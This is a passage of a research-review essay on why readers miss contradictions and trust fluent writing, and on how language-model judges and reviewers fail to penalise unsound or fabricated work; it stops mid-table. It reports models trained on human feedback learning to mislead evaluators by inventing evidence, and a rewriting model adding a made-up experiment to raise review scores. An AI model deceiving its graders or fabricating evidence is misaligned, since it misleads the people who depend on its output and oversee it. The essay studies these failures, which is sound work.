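Markman (1979), in *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, gave schoolchildren short essays that contradicted themselves. In one, fish at the bottom of the ocean can't see colours because there is no light, yet some of them recognise their food by its colour. Children noticed more contradictions when both claims were explicit than when they had to infer one. But even 12-year-olds accepted many essays with seemingly obvious contradictions. They remembered the information well when asked, could draw the necessary inferences, and weren't generally reluctant to question the experimenter.

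Adults also believe they have understood texts that contradict themselves. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, first used a 1,600-word text about how people perceive size. Its last key passage contradicted something implied earlier in the text. In one version of the study, 95% of readers were confident that they had understood that passage. In interviews, none of them said they had noticed the contradiction but not reported it.

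The main experiment made the task much easier. The contradiction was between the last two sentences of a short text. The researchers showed 94 students examples of contradictions and told them to look for more. Each student read one sound text and two flawed ones. Half read a single paragraph per text, and the others read the same paragraph after two introductory ones.

The contradiction also came in two wordings. In a text on politics, one sentence mentioned "erratic changes" in voters' opinions. In one version, the next sentence referred to "this stability", as if the reader already knew about it. In the other, the next sentence presented the stability as new information, with the phrase "thus stabilizing political opinions". The table shows how often students missed the contradiction, and how often they missed it but rated their understanding at 3 or 4 on a four-point scale.

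| Length of text | Contradiction presented as | Missed | Missed, with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | already known | 11% | 6% |
| One paragraph | new | 32% | 15% |
| Three paragraphs | already known | 36% | 23% |
| Three paragraphs | new | 62% | 51% |

Students' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed a contradiction. Those who missed one gave a confidence rating of 3 or 4 in 68% of cases, compared with 80% for those who found it. Students with three-paragraph texts found 64% of the contradictions when the text presented the contradictory information as already known, but they also reported a contradiction in the last two sentences of 19% of the sound texts. They were about as good as the imperfect detector in the earlier calculation, whose reports divided the odds that a text is reliable by only 1.36.

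Newer experiments give similar results when the contradictory statements are further apart. *Validation of illustrated texts* (Frick and Schüler, 2026) had 180 people read 20 stories of about 16 sentences each and judge whether each sentence was consistent with the earlier ones. In one story, two men in a park watch others play cards, and later one of them wants to go back to the chess game. Readers missed 43% of these inconsistencies but wrongly rejected only 4% of the consistent sentences.

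A picture of the card game next to the text didn't help readers. They missed even more in two further experiments, where the text mentioned only "a game" and only the picture showed that it was cards.

### Why readers miss them

Readers can miss a contradiction even when they remember the earlier statement. Singer and colleagues (2023), in *Text validation*, used stories like the one about the chess game. Readers slowed down at the inconsistent sentences, but a second group, asked to judge those sentences, overlooked almost half of the inconsistencies. When the researchers turned the sentences into direct questions, people answered about as accurately for the inconsistent stories as for the consistent ones. The slower reading suggests that readers at least partly detected the conflict, but many never became aware of it.

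One explanation is that people compare statements only loosely with what they know. In 1981, Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", although they knew Noah built the ark. This mistake, now known as the Moses illusion, largely disappears if the question names Nixon instead. Later experiments counted against the explanations that people notice the wrong name but politely ignore it, mishear it, or recall too little of the story. The remaining explanation is that people accept a rough match between the question and what they remember, and Moses is similar enough to Noah because both are Old Testament figures.

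Some theories of reading extend this to whole texts. In the one Frick and Schüler describe, readers automatically compare new information with related memories, mostly based on shared features, and move on once the text seems coherent enough for their purpose. Psychologists call this good-enough reading, and it usually saves effort without causing problems. For example, a reader who wants to know how an afternoon in the park ended doesn't need to remember which game the strangers were playing.

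Readers can also miss a contradiction because they check a sentence only against the text near it. Glenberg and colleagues suggest that a phrase such as "this stability" sends readers back to find what it refers to, which exposes the contradiction. When a sentence presents the same idea as new, readers connect it to whatever is nearest. They then feel they have understood, because people assume they understand a text until something interrupts them, as an unknown word does, and a smoothly worded contradiction may not interrupt them.

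Some readers repair incoherent text without realising it. In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, Otero and Kintsch (1992) gave people brief paragraphs containing contradictory statements and later asked them to recall the paragraphs. Many hadn't noticed the contradiction, and these readers often remembered only one of the conflicting statements, remembered neither, or had explained the conflict away. In one paragraph, people read that scientists had until now achieved superconductivity only by cooling materials, and a few sentences later that scientists had until now achieved it by heating them. A reader can reconcile the two by supposing that cooling was the old method and heating is the new one, though the paragraph doesn't support that.

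Otero and Kintsch simulated how readers miss contradictions, using a model of comprehension in which a text first activates many ideas and the most interconnected ones then survive. Richter and Singer (2017) describe this second step as making the reader's picture of the text as coherent as possible. In the simulations, readers who missed the contradiction relied too heavily on their overall interpretation, so a statement that didn't fit dropped out. The reader then understands the text as coherent despite the contradiction, and may credit the writer for that coherence.

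Researchers disagree about how much memory explains the failure to notice contradictions. The experiments in *What causes children's failures to detect inconsistencies in text?* linked missed contradictions more to incomplete recall than to difficulty comparing statements. But Markman's 12-year-olds and Singer's adults could retrieve the information they needed. The two explanations may apply to different texts, since a child who finds a passage hard to follow may not have both statements in mind.

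Richter and Rapp point out that readers do routinely detect inconsistencies when the text reminds them of the relevant earlier information. Reading speed may matter too. In an experiment from *Discrepancy detection and vulnerability to misleading postevent information* (1986), people who naturally read more slowly were more likely to notice that a narrative differed from what they remembered of an event. This is a correlation, and it may arise because careful people read more slowly.

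### Ease of reading and judged truth

A reader who hasn't noticed any contradiction still has to decide whether to believe the text, and can use how easily it reads as a cue. But that ease can come from things that don't affect whether a statement is true. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists the contrast between print and background, the readability of handwriting and fonts, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent.

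In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether the contrast between text and background affects how true a statement seems. They showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, some about well-known cities and some about obscure ones. Students judged statements in highly visible colours, such as dark blue, to be true more often than chance, and those in paler colours, such as yellow, about as often as chance.

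The effect was small, with a standardised difference, d, of 0.13. This is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the ratings:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

If ratings followed a bell curve, a d of 0.13 would mean that a randomly chosen high-contrast statement gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen low-contrast one about 54% of the time.

High-contrast print may not make statements seem truer at all. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies to replicate a later version of the finding, in which statements were supposed to seem truer when the print unexpectedly switched from hard to easy to read. Neither the contrast nor the switch affected judgements of truth. People did read the high-contrast statements faster, so the print made reading easier without making the statements more believable.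 Aktepe and Heck also combined their data with published studies and concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought.

Repetition has a larger and better-established effect. In a typical experiment, people read a list of statements and later judge the truth of a mixture of old and new ones. In *Is it all about the feeling?*, they do this after ten minutes and again after a week. A 2010 meta-analysis by Alice Dechêne and colleagues put the effect at d = 0.49. On the same assumption, this means a repeated statement is rated truer than a new one about 64% of the time. Ease of processing is a leading explanation, but a repeated statement is also more familiar and has more connections in memory, so the result doesn't show that smooth prose would have the same effect.

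Rhyme is closer to writing style than contrast is. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a review of 40 articles, describes an experiment from 2000 in which people judged rhymed aphorisms more accurate than unrhymed ones. "Woes unite foes" seemed truer than "woes unite enemies", although the two mean the same thing.

Most of these studies use single sentences on subjects that participants know little about and provide no other evidence, whereas an evaluator usually has more information. The evaluator's task may also reduce the effect of repetition, which disappeared in recent experiments when researchers told people to concentrate on accuracy. But an evaluator who doesn't know the facts still has to judge accuracy somehow, and the experiments don't show that people would do so by checking for consistency.

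### Profound nonsense and meaningless mathematics

Some sentences read well but contain almost nothing that could be true or false. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues studied these in *On the Reception and Detection of Pseudo-Profound Bullshit* (2015), using websites that randomly combine impressive words into grammatical sentences, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". In the first study, about 280 students rated how profound such sentences were, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). The average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound, and about a quarter of the students gave an average rating of 3 or more.

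People who did better on tests of analytic thinking rated the incoherent statements as less profound. In later studies, participants rated plain factual sentences as much less profound than the incoherent statements and well-known motivational sayings as more profound, so they did distinguish between kinds of sentences. Researchers have since given similar incoherent statements to language models.

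Craig Dalton objected in 2016 that a randomly generated sentence can still lead a reader to a worthwhile thought. That is a fair point about profundity, but profundity isn't truth, and a reader who finds a sentence profound may not believe any particular claim because of it. Still, the ratings show that readers can credit a text with meaning they supplied themselves, as they do when they repair a contradiction. A consistency check wouldn't catch these sentences either, because nothing clearly contradicts a sentence without a clear meaning.

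In *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson gave 200 people with postgraduate degrees a task closer to an evaluator's job. They judged the quality of research from two published abstracts, one from anthropology and one from sociology. Eriksson had added a sentence from an unrelated paper to one of the abstracts, with an equation that made no sense in context. Participants tended to rate the abstract with the equation more highly.

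He didn't find the effect among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. Probably they could see the equation was irrelevant, or at least weren't impressed by it, while others assumed it reflected expertise they lacked. He used only two abstracts and one equation, so the size of the effect may differ for other texts.

Deena Weisberg and colleagues reported a similar result in 2008. Irrelevant information about the brain made bad explanations of psychological findings more satisfying to ordinary readers and neuroscience students, but not to experts.

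In these experiments the added material probably made the text harder to read. Apparent sophistication misled people, so a reader can trust a text too much without finding it fluent.

### When ease is a reasonable cue

Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach argued in 2010 that people are justified in taking ease of reading as a sign of truth when they encounter more true statements than false ones. Their reasoning resembles Lewis's argument about agreeing witnesses, except that the reader relies on a sense of familiarity instead of counting the witnesses who agree.

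Suppose, using invented numbers, a reader has already come across 30% of the true claims on a subject and 10% of the false ones. If she recognises exactly those claims as familiar, a true claim is three times as likely to be familiar to her as a false one, a likelihood ratio of 3. But if advertisers repeat their false claims until she has come across 30% of the false ones too, the ratio falls to 1, and familiarity no longer helps her tell true claims from false ones.

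People can also learn to distrust statements that are easy to process. In experiments Unkelbach published in 2007, participants first practised on statements and learned which were true. If the easy statements in practice had been false, participants later became more likely to judge easy statements false. People may therefore learn to trust easy statements because doing so works in their surroundings, and the habit could persist for a while after those surroundings change.

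Even in a favourable environment, ease of reading is evidence of truth only when it comes from something connected with truth. A text can be easy to read because its parts fit together, or because its claims agree with what the reader knows and has heard from others, and all of these can be evidence. A clear font also makes a text easier to read but isn't evidence that it is true, and readers often can't tell which of these causes made the reading easy.

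Readers are better at discounting an irrelevant cause of difficulty when it is conspicuous. In the five experiments reported in Daniel Oppenheimer's *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), hard-to-read fonts made authors seem less intelligent. But when the difficulty had an obvious outside cause, such as a printer low on toner, readers overcompensated and rated the author more favourably.

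His main finding was that needlessly long words also make a writer seem less intelligent. When he replaced words in application essays with longer synonyms, readers judged the writers less intelligent. In another experiment, he simplified the wording of a dissertation abstract, and its author seemed more intelligent.

This seems to conflict with Eriksson's result, but readers could judge the need for long words more easily than the need for an equation. Anyone who knows the short word for something can tell that the long one adds nothing, while someone who doesn't understand an equation can't tell whether it is needed and may assume that it is. So needless complexity probably counts against a writer when readers can recognise it as needless, and may help when they can't. No experiment described here compared the two situations directly, and readers judged the author's intelligence in one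 case and the quality of research in the other.

### Polished answers from language models

Language models make fluent writing weaker evidence of reliability, because they can write fluently even when their claims are wrong. Suppose that 80% of reliable texts and 40% of unreliable ones used to be well written. Good prose then doubled the odds that a text was reliable. If everyone now uses a model to polish their drafts, and 95% of both kinds are well written, good prose leaves the odds unchanged. A reader who starts at even odds and still raises their estimate to 67% when a text is well written will be overconfident about most texts.

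Mark Steyvers and colleagues measured this overconfidence in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025). Participants saw questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the default explanations. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, even when the answers were no more accurate.

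Rewording the explanations to match the model's own uncertainty reduced the overconfidence and helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Wording can therefore be useful evidence when it depends on how likely the answer is to be right. The models were older, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the size of the gap may have changed.

Training can make the problem worse by rewarding answers that people approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares small models before and after this kind of training. People had three to ten minutes to check each answer. After training, the models were no better at the tasks, but the share of their wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18 points on programming problems.

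The trained models had learned, among other things, to invent evidence and to argue consistently for a wrong answer, which a check for contradictions would miss. More time might have helped the evaluators, but people who grade many answers rarely have much.

People who check documents for a living may not do much better when a forgery looks right. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents replace the owner's name, address and account numbers in 47 genuine financial documents with those of three fictitious applicants. The layout and all the amounts stayed the same. The edits left some numbers that didn't match, and the researchers deliberately kept these mismatches.

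Three people experienced in reviewing loan applications each checked one applicant's documents without knowing that anyone had altered them. Of their 132 judgements, 115 were "clear". Only 14 (10.6%) raised a concern that traced back to the forgery, and all 14 involved mismatched numbers.

| Mismatch in the reviewed file | Judgements | Concerns traced to the forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Between two places in the same file | 23 | 9 (39%) |
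| Only with another file | 78 | 5 (6%) |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

The reviewers found far more of the mismatches within a file than of those between files, which fits the evidence that readers check for consistency locally. Consistency was also the only cue that worked. Some reviewers complained that a statement's background looked wrong or that transactions seemed cropped, but the genuine statements had the same features.

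The study is too small to estimate how well the profession would do. All the documents came from one person, the same mismatch could appear in many files, and the reviewers earned only $25 or $30 each. The test included no genuine applications, so nobody knows how often the reviewers would have raised false alarms. The researchers also work for a company that sells fraud detection.

In the 14 cases where reviewers reported a real mismatch, they called the file suspicious 12 times and asked for more information twice. This suggests that people lose trust once they notice a contradiction, even in a document that looks perfect. But Ren and colleagues compared the reviewers' reasons with the originals only for files the reviewers hadn't cleared, so these figures leave out any reviewer who noticed a mismatch and cleared the file anyway.

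## How language models judge fluent but unsound writing

People often miss contradictions, and features unrelated to truth can affect what they believe. Language models used as judges may have similar weaknesses. They were trained to predict text, so they might favour predictable text even when its reasoning is unsound. Several studies found that model reviewers failed to mark down unsound work, but there is weaker evidence that model judges reward fluency itself.

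### How a judge model reaches a verdict

A judge model receives instructions, criteria and the text to grade, sometimes with a reference answer. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes three formats: pointwise, where the model scores one text; pairwise, where it picks the better of two; and listwise, where it ranks several. The model may also explain its verdict or suggest improvements. Developers use the verdicts to compare systems, label data and train other models, so a judge's bias can spread to the models it helps train.

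Suppose a judge gives account B of the Eastmere flood separate scores from 1 to 5 for fluency and consistency. The text gives 240 houses and the table gives 210, so the account might deserve a 5 for fluency and a 2 for consistency. But its fluency could raise the consistency score. The instructions may mix the two qualities, as some coherence prompts do, or the judge may use a different definition of consistency from the one it was given. A good overall impression could also raise every score. If the prompt asks for only one overall score, readers can't tell how much fluency contributed to it.

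In measurement theory, discriminant validity means that a score for one quality doesn't reflect a different one. Chehbouni and colleagues cite two studies that question whether judge models' scores meet this standard. Hu and colleagues found that models often followed their own interpretation of the criteria and conflated qualities such as fluency and relevance. Feuer and colleagues found that judges had strong implicit biases about how much each criterion should count.

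Researchers usually validate a judge model by correlating its scores with human ratings, but this may not reveal whether the judge mistakes fluency for accuracy. If the better summaries in a collection are usually both more fluent and more accurate, even a judge that responded only to fluency would agree fairly well with human ratings of accuracy. Judge models and human raters may also be given different instructions, as Chehbouni and colleagues found when they compared how researchers had used SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings. The original raters scored the fluency of individual sentences from 1 to 5, with five summaries in front of them. One later study gave the judge model a different definition of fluency and a scale from 1 to 3, and another gave it no definition.

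A stronger test changes one quality of a text, leaves the others alone, and checks which scores move.

### Do judges prefer predictable text?

Judge models tend to favour answers they wrote themselves. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible explanation from Wataoka and colleagues, that judges favour low-perplexity text in general. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model, so such a preference would favour them.

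Zhou and colleagues tested whether perplexity could also explain a bias towards answers in English. They gave judge models multiple-choice questions with one right and one wrong answer, often in different languages, and told them to ignore the language. Most of the models favoured the English answer when the question was in English. English text is plentiful in training data, so the models might favour English answers simply because those answers are more predictable.

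An answer can also have high perplexity just because the judge would have phrased it differently. To reduce this problem, the researchers had each judge answer the question itself, then used GPT-4.1 to rewrite both candidate answers in that judge's phrasing. They calculated perplexity over only the words that carried the answer. They measured preference as the difference between the log-probabilities of choosing each answer.

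They report detailed results for M-Prometheus-14B, an open model made for judging in many languages. When it compared English and Chinese answers, its preference correlated with the difference in perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4. Squaring these values gives the share of the variation in preference that perplexity accounts for, about 9% to 16%. The researchers also compared two regressions:

y = α₀ + α₁Δ

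y = β₀ + β₁Δ + Σ γₙ 1(l = n)

Here y is the preference for the first answer and Δ is the difference in log perplexity. The sum in the second equation gives each language n its own constant γₙ. Adding these constants explained more of the variation, especially for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. The improvement for Chinese was much smaller. Perplexity therefore doesn't fully explain the language bias, although Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that leftover differences in phrasing may have made perplexity look less important than it is.

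The modest correlation isn't clear evidence of a bias towards fluency, because some of it may come from the model's knowledge. A model that has learned the right answer will usually assign it a higher probability, and will also choose it because it is right. Separating the two effects would require answers that differ in wording but not in truth. Short quiz answers also reveal little about how a model judges a long, fluent argument.

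Wu and Aji tested the preference for style more directly. *Faithful or Fabricated?* reports that the judge models in their study preferred eloquent but less accurate answers and justified the choice by praising the writing.

### Sentences that only sound profound

In an early test, Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023, *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*) asked six models to rate how profound they found sentences with style but almost no content. These were pseudo-profound sentences from the psychology experiments, such as "Consciousness is the growth of coherence, and of us." GPT-4's average rating was 3.70 on the five-point scale, compared with 2.56 from people. Newly written sentences of the same kind got similar ratings, so the result probably didn't depend on GPT-4 having seen the originals in training.

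GPT-4 also rated mundane and motivational sentences higher than people did, by a similar margin. Its high ratings for pseudo-profound sentences may therefore reflect a tendency to overrate all sentences. But four of the other models overrated only the pseudo-profound sentences, or overrated them most. The remaining model, Tk-Instruct, underrated both the pseudo-profound and the motivational sentences.

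Llama 2 gave higher ratings with training on human feedback than without it. This suggests that learning to please people can make a judge more generous, but the comparison covers only one pair of models. All six models are now several generations old.

### Research papers with faulty reasoning

A research paper makes clear claims, and a reader can check whether its results support its conclusions. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested whether language models make this check when reviewing papers. They altered 133 papers accepted at major AI and language-processing conferences so that the reasoning was faulty but the prose remained fluent.

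They treat a paper's reasoning as a hierarchy. The method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions together support the main findings. A finding is sound only if everything beneath it is sound and is enough to support it. GPT-4o-mini extracted this structure from each paper, then broke one of the connections and edited the text to match. The edits were of three kinds:

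- Changing a finding. A paper whose speech model had beaten text-only systems and earlier speech models now claimed that it beat all existing models.
- Changing a conclusion. A paper that had measured a 5% gain in accuracy now also claimed a 7% gain that no experiment had produced.
- Changing a result. A score of 0.907 in a table became 0.807, so it no longer supported the conclusion based on it.

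Some of these edits create contradictions, while others produce claims that go further than the evidence. Both make the paper less coherent.

Any edit might change a review by chance, so Dycke and Gurevych also made 540 harmless edits to compare with the 391 harmful ones. The harmless edits switched sentences between active and passive voice, switched between British and American spelling, added small language errors, or moved tables and captions. Twelve automatic reviewers reviewed the original and edited papers. Nine were general models, including GPT-4.1, with a reviewing prompt; two had extra training on peer reviews; and one was a system of several cooperating models.

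Reviewers that reacted to the faulty reasoning should have commented more on soundness, made fewer positive comments and given lower scores. None of the twelve reacted significantly more to the harmful edits than to the harmless ones on any of these measures. The result closest to significance was the change in positive comments from a small DeepSeek model. Its p-value was 0.011, but correcting for the number of reviewers tested raised it to 0.068, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

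A non-significant result can also mean that a study was too small. To compare the sizes of the reactions, Dycke and Gurevych calculated

z = |mean change after harmful edits − mean change after harmless edits| / standard deviation after harmless edits

and averaged it over the three measures. The most responsive reviewer had a z of 0.126, and GPT-4.1 had 0.078. An artificial reviewer that always mentioned the planted flaw and lowered its score had a z of 1.70, so the method could detect a proper reaction. By a rough calculation that ignores the correction for multiple tests, this many edits would usually be enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. A small reaction could have escaped notice, but a strong one would probably have shown up.

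The standard deviations were large, though, because the reviews were unstable. Harmless edits alone, such as spelling changes, could alter much of the content of the reviews. Dycke and Gurevych compared the reviews from before and after such an edit and measured the proportion of all their assertions that appeared in both. The average was between 0.27 and 0.57, depending on the reviewer.

Three researchers checked a sample of the planted flaws and judged that about 90% damaged the paper's soundness, but their agreement on this question was low, at 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The study didn't test whether human reviewers would notice the flaws, and they might have missed many too. GPT-4.1, the newest model tested, dates from April 2025, so current models may react more strongly to such flaws.

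The study also gives little evidence that fluency drives the verdict. The harmless edits included spelling and grammar mistakes in a fifth of the paragraphs, yet for most reviewers the average change after harmless edits was close to zero. That average combines four kinds of edit, so it could hide a small penalty for mistakes. Still, the reviewers' main failure was that their verdicts didn't follow consistency, and the experiment didn't show that they followed fluency instead.

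### Rewriting papers to raise their scores

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models score papers higher after a model has rewritten them. GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 rewrote each of 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as reviewers. The study used four rewriting prompts, which made 24 combinations of rewriter, prompt and reviewer.

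Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and the increase was statistically significant in nearly every combination. The change is small on that scale, where 4 means just below the acceptance threshold and 6 just above, but it could help a paper near the threshold without any new research.

Baumann and colleagues attribute the increase to stylistic changes. The rewrites did add emphatic words such as "robust", about 34 per paper, and removed 23. But they also added about 52 hedging words such as "may" and removed 29. Adding hedges is less obviously an attempt to impress, since the right qualifications make an overstated paper more accurate.

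The experiment didn't hold the content fixed. The researchers gave the rewriting model an AI review of the paper and instructed it to address every weakness the review raised, add missing comparisons and deepen the analysis. They then closely inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least one point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but one paper had gained an invented experiment with made-up accuracy figures, and another had gained a theorem without a proof. One reasonable addition was a section on the social impact of a method for making fake videos that are hard to detect.

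The 0.45 points may therefore combine several effects. Some reviewers may have rewarded more confident prose, others real clarifications, and others invented evidence that they believed. Believing invented evidence is a serious failure, but it is different from preferring fluent writing, and a human reader might also believe a made-up experiment that fits the rest of the paper. To isolate the effect of style, researchers could have a model improve only the wording, without seeing a review, and then check that every claim and number stayed the same.

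The increases tended to be larger with the GPT reviewers than with Claude. Both rewriting models were GPT models, so this fits the known tendency of judges to prefer their own writing, but it could also come from some other difference between the reviewers.

### Noticing a flaw and lowering the verdict

A model judge can give unsound work a high score because it misses the flaw, or because it detects the flaw but doesn't lower the score. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that model reviewers gave some fabricated papers scores high enough for acceptance, often after raising concerns about the papers' integrity.

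The chance that a flaw lowers a verdict is the product of two probabilities:

P(flaw lowers the score) = P(judge notices it) × P(judge lowers the score, if it notices)

Suppose a judge notices 64% of contradictions, as GPT-5 did with the inserted errors in long documents, and lowers the score for half of those, or 32% of all contradictions. Suppose it also gives low scores to 20% of consistent texts for other reasons. With the contradiction rates assumed in the earlier calculation, a low score then reduces the odds that a text is reliable by a factor of only 1.11. If the judge lowered the score for every contradiction it noticed, the factor would be 1.36.

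Leaving the score unchanged is sometimes correct. A wrong cross-reference in an appendix shouldn't lead to rejection of a good paper, and reviewers have to weigh soundness against other qualities such as originality. But an unchanged score is a serious failure when the flaw undermines a central claim.

Dycke and Gurevych's results don't show which of the two steps failed, because they compared whole reviews. A review might have mentioned the planted flaw but left out another complaint, and so looked no more critical overall. To find out, researchers would need to check whether each review mentions the planted flaw as well as record its score.

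Baumann and colleagues told their language model reviewers to apply very high standards and to list a paper's weaknesses before rating it. GPT-5.1 still gave an average rating of 7.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 6.1, while the conference's human reviewers averaged 4.3. Listing weaknesses first evidently doesn't guarantee a strict score. It may still help, but the study didn't compare this order with the reverse.

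An average can also hide a flaw that the judge has noticed and scored correctly. If a text gets 2 out of 5 for accuracy and 5 each for completeness, conciseness and fluency, its average is 4.25, and anyone who sees only the average would think the text was very good.

### Evidence that models criticise papers well

Models can be good at finding flaws in papers, at least according to experts who rated their criticisms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and others from AI reviewers. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered, and whether it came with enough evidence.

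GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a measure combining all three, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported.

This comparison favours the AI reviewers in some ways. They could make at most five criticisms per paper and averaged about four, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine. A reviewer who lists only the most important problems will usually score better per criticism than one who also lists small corrections. The AI reviewers also had to support each point with quotations, which probably helped their scores for evidence.

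Kim and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Dycke and Gurevych. Kim and colleagues used newer models that could inspect supplementary files and code, and they rated the reviewers' criticisms. They didn't plant known flaws, so their ratings can't show how often a reviewer made good criticisms but missed the most important error. They also found that AI reviewers lost track of content across long papers and supplementary files, and exaggerated minor problems.

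AAAI, another AI conference, tried AI reviews alongside human ones in 2026. According to Baumann and colleagues, survey participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine qualities, including identifying technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors and to make too much of small issues.

Neither source tested whether the AI reviewers' final scores followed from their criticisms. Someone using a model to find flaws could therefore treat its criticisms as the main result, check the important ones, and give less weight to the score.

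### Which remedies researchers have measured

Showing the judge rated examples has worked in one case. When Herrera-Berg and colleagues included one or three in the prompt, GPT-4's ratings of pseudo-profound sentences fell to about the human level. Its ratings of mundane and motivational sentences didn't change significantly, so the examples didn't simply lower all its ratings. The examples had much less effect on the other models. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made no significant difference.

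More elaborate reviewing systems didn't solve the problem in Dycke and Gurevych's experiment. Four models reviewed the papers with and without the conference's guidelines. Three reacted slightly more to the faulty reasoning without the guidelines, but none reacted significantly in either case. The two reviewers with extra training, the system of cooperating models, and the small DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason before answering, didn't react significantly either.

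*Faithful or Fabricated?* tested a more structured procedure, called Proof-Before-Preference, for comparing two summaries:

1. For each summary and criterion, the judge writes a short note that quotes the source. It can't change these notes later.
2. It scores each criterion using only the notes.
3. It combines the scores and ranks the summaries.

The procedure is meant to stop the judge from choosing a winner first and finding reasons afterwards. In the experiment, the same summaries were given true, false or meaningless labels. For example, the labels identifying which summary came from a language model were swapped. Wordiness and a confident tone could also sway the judges. The study reports that irrelevant cues affected judges using the procedure much less than judges using the baseline methods, which included reasoning through the criteria without fixed notes.

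| Remedy | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rated examples | GPT-4, pseudo-profound sentences | Ratings fell to about the human level |
| Step-by-step reasoning | GPT-4, pseudo-profound sentences | No significant change |
| Conference guidelines | Four models, papers with faulty reasoning | No significant reaction to the flaws |
| Extra training or cooperating models | Three systems, papers with faulty reasoning | No significant reaction to the flaws |
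| Fixed notes before scoring | Summaries with irrelevant cues | Less influence from the cues |

Fixed notes might also reduce the influence of fluency, but that experiment tested other cues. Scoring criteria separately lets an evaluator who cares about truth ignore the fluency score or refuse to let it offset a low accuracy score. This works only if the judge keeps the criteria apart when it scores them, and the studies that Chehbouni and colleagues cite suggest that judges often don't. Similarly, if the judge overlooks the conflict between 240 and 210 houses when it writes the notes, the later steps can't take it into account.

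## What goes wrong when coherence stands in for source reliability

Even an evaluator who catches every contradiction in a text and lowers its score by the right amount has judged only that text. The fourth premise extends the verdict to the source, treating a coherent text as a sign that the writer's other statements are true. This can lead a reader to trust a source that tells a false story consistently, or to reject an honest source whose account is muddled. Language models must also choose between sources when they answer from conflicting search results, and in tests so far coherence has had little to do with which document they rely on.

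### Relevance to the question

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied how models choose between real web pages that disagree. They used GPT-4 to write disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and Google searches to find pages supporting each answer. A model then read one paragraph from each side and answered using only those two. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer that paragraph supported.

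Across five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, readability made no difference to the win rate. Low perplexity had a small effect that varied between models. For every model except GPT-4, the best predictor of the win rate was how closely the paragraph matched the question in meaning.

Wan and colleagues then edited the paragraphs and compared the effect with that of adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone left the win rate about the same or lowered it. Opening the paragraph with a sentence that named the question raised the win rate substantially, although such a sentence contains no evidence.

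These models couldn't have weighed the sources, because Wan and colleagues left out the web addresses and publication dates. It was also sometimes reasonable for the models to prefer the more relevant paragraph. When the question was whether coral snakes live in Africa, one paragraph described the African species and the other described where coral snakes live in the United States. Both paragraphs can be true, but the first answers the question.

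### Source names and repetition

In Schuster, Gautam and Markert's *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), the models did see the source of each claim. The researchers made 7,440 pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and organisations. The tables in each pair differed in one value, such as a date of birth, and no model could know which value was right. Each table carried the name of an invented government agency, newspaper, social media user or private person. The researchers tested 13 open models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

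To isolate the effect of the names, Schuster and colleagues compared the probability of table A's value with and without them:

source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

If a model at first gives A's value a probability of 50%, and then 65% once A is labelled with an agency's name and B with a username, its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. The researchers showed every pair in both orders because models also tend to favour a value for its position in the pair.

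All 13 models gave more weight to a table with a source than to one without. Eleven preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual, and governments ranked first overall, followed by newspapers and then individuals. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. These preferences are a sensible starting point for a reader with no other information, but the institutions were all fictional, so the models were responding to official-sounding names, which anyone can choose.

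Repetition could reverse the ranking. Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government agency against a claim from social media, which they presented in three ways.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift in preference | Source the models then preferred |
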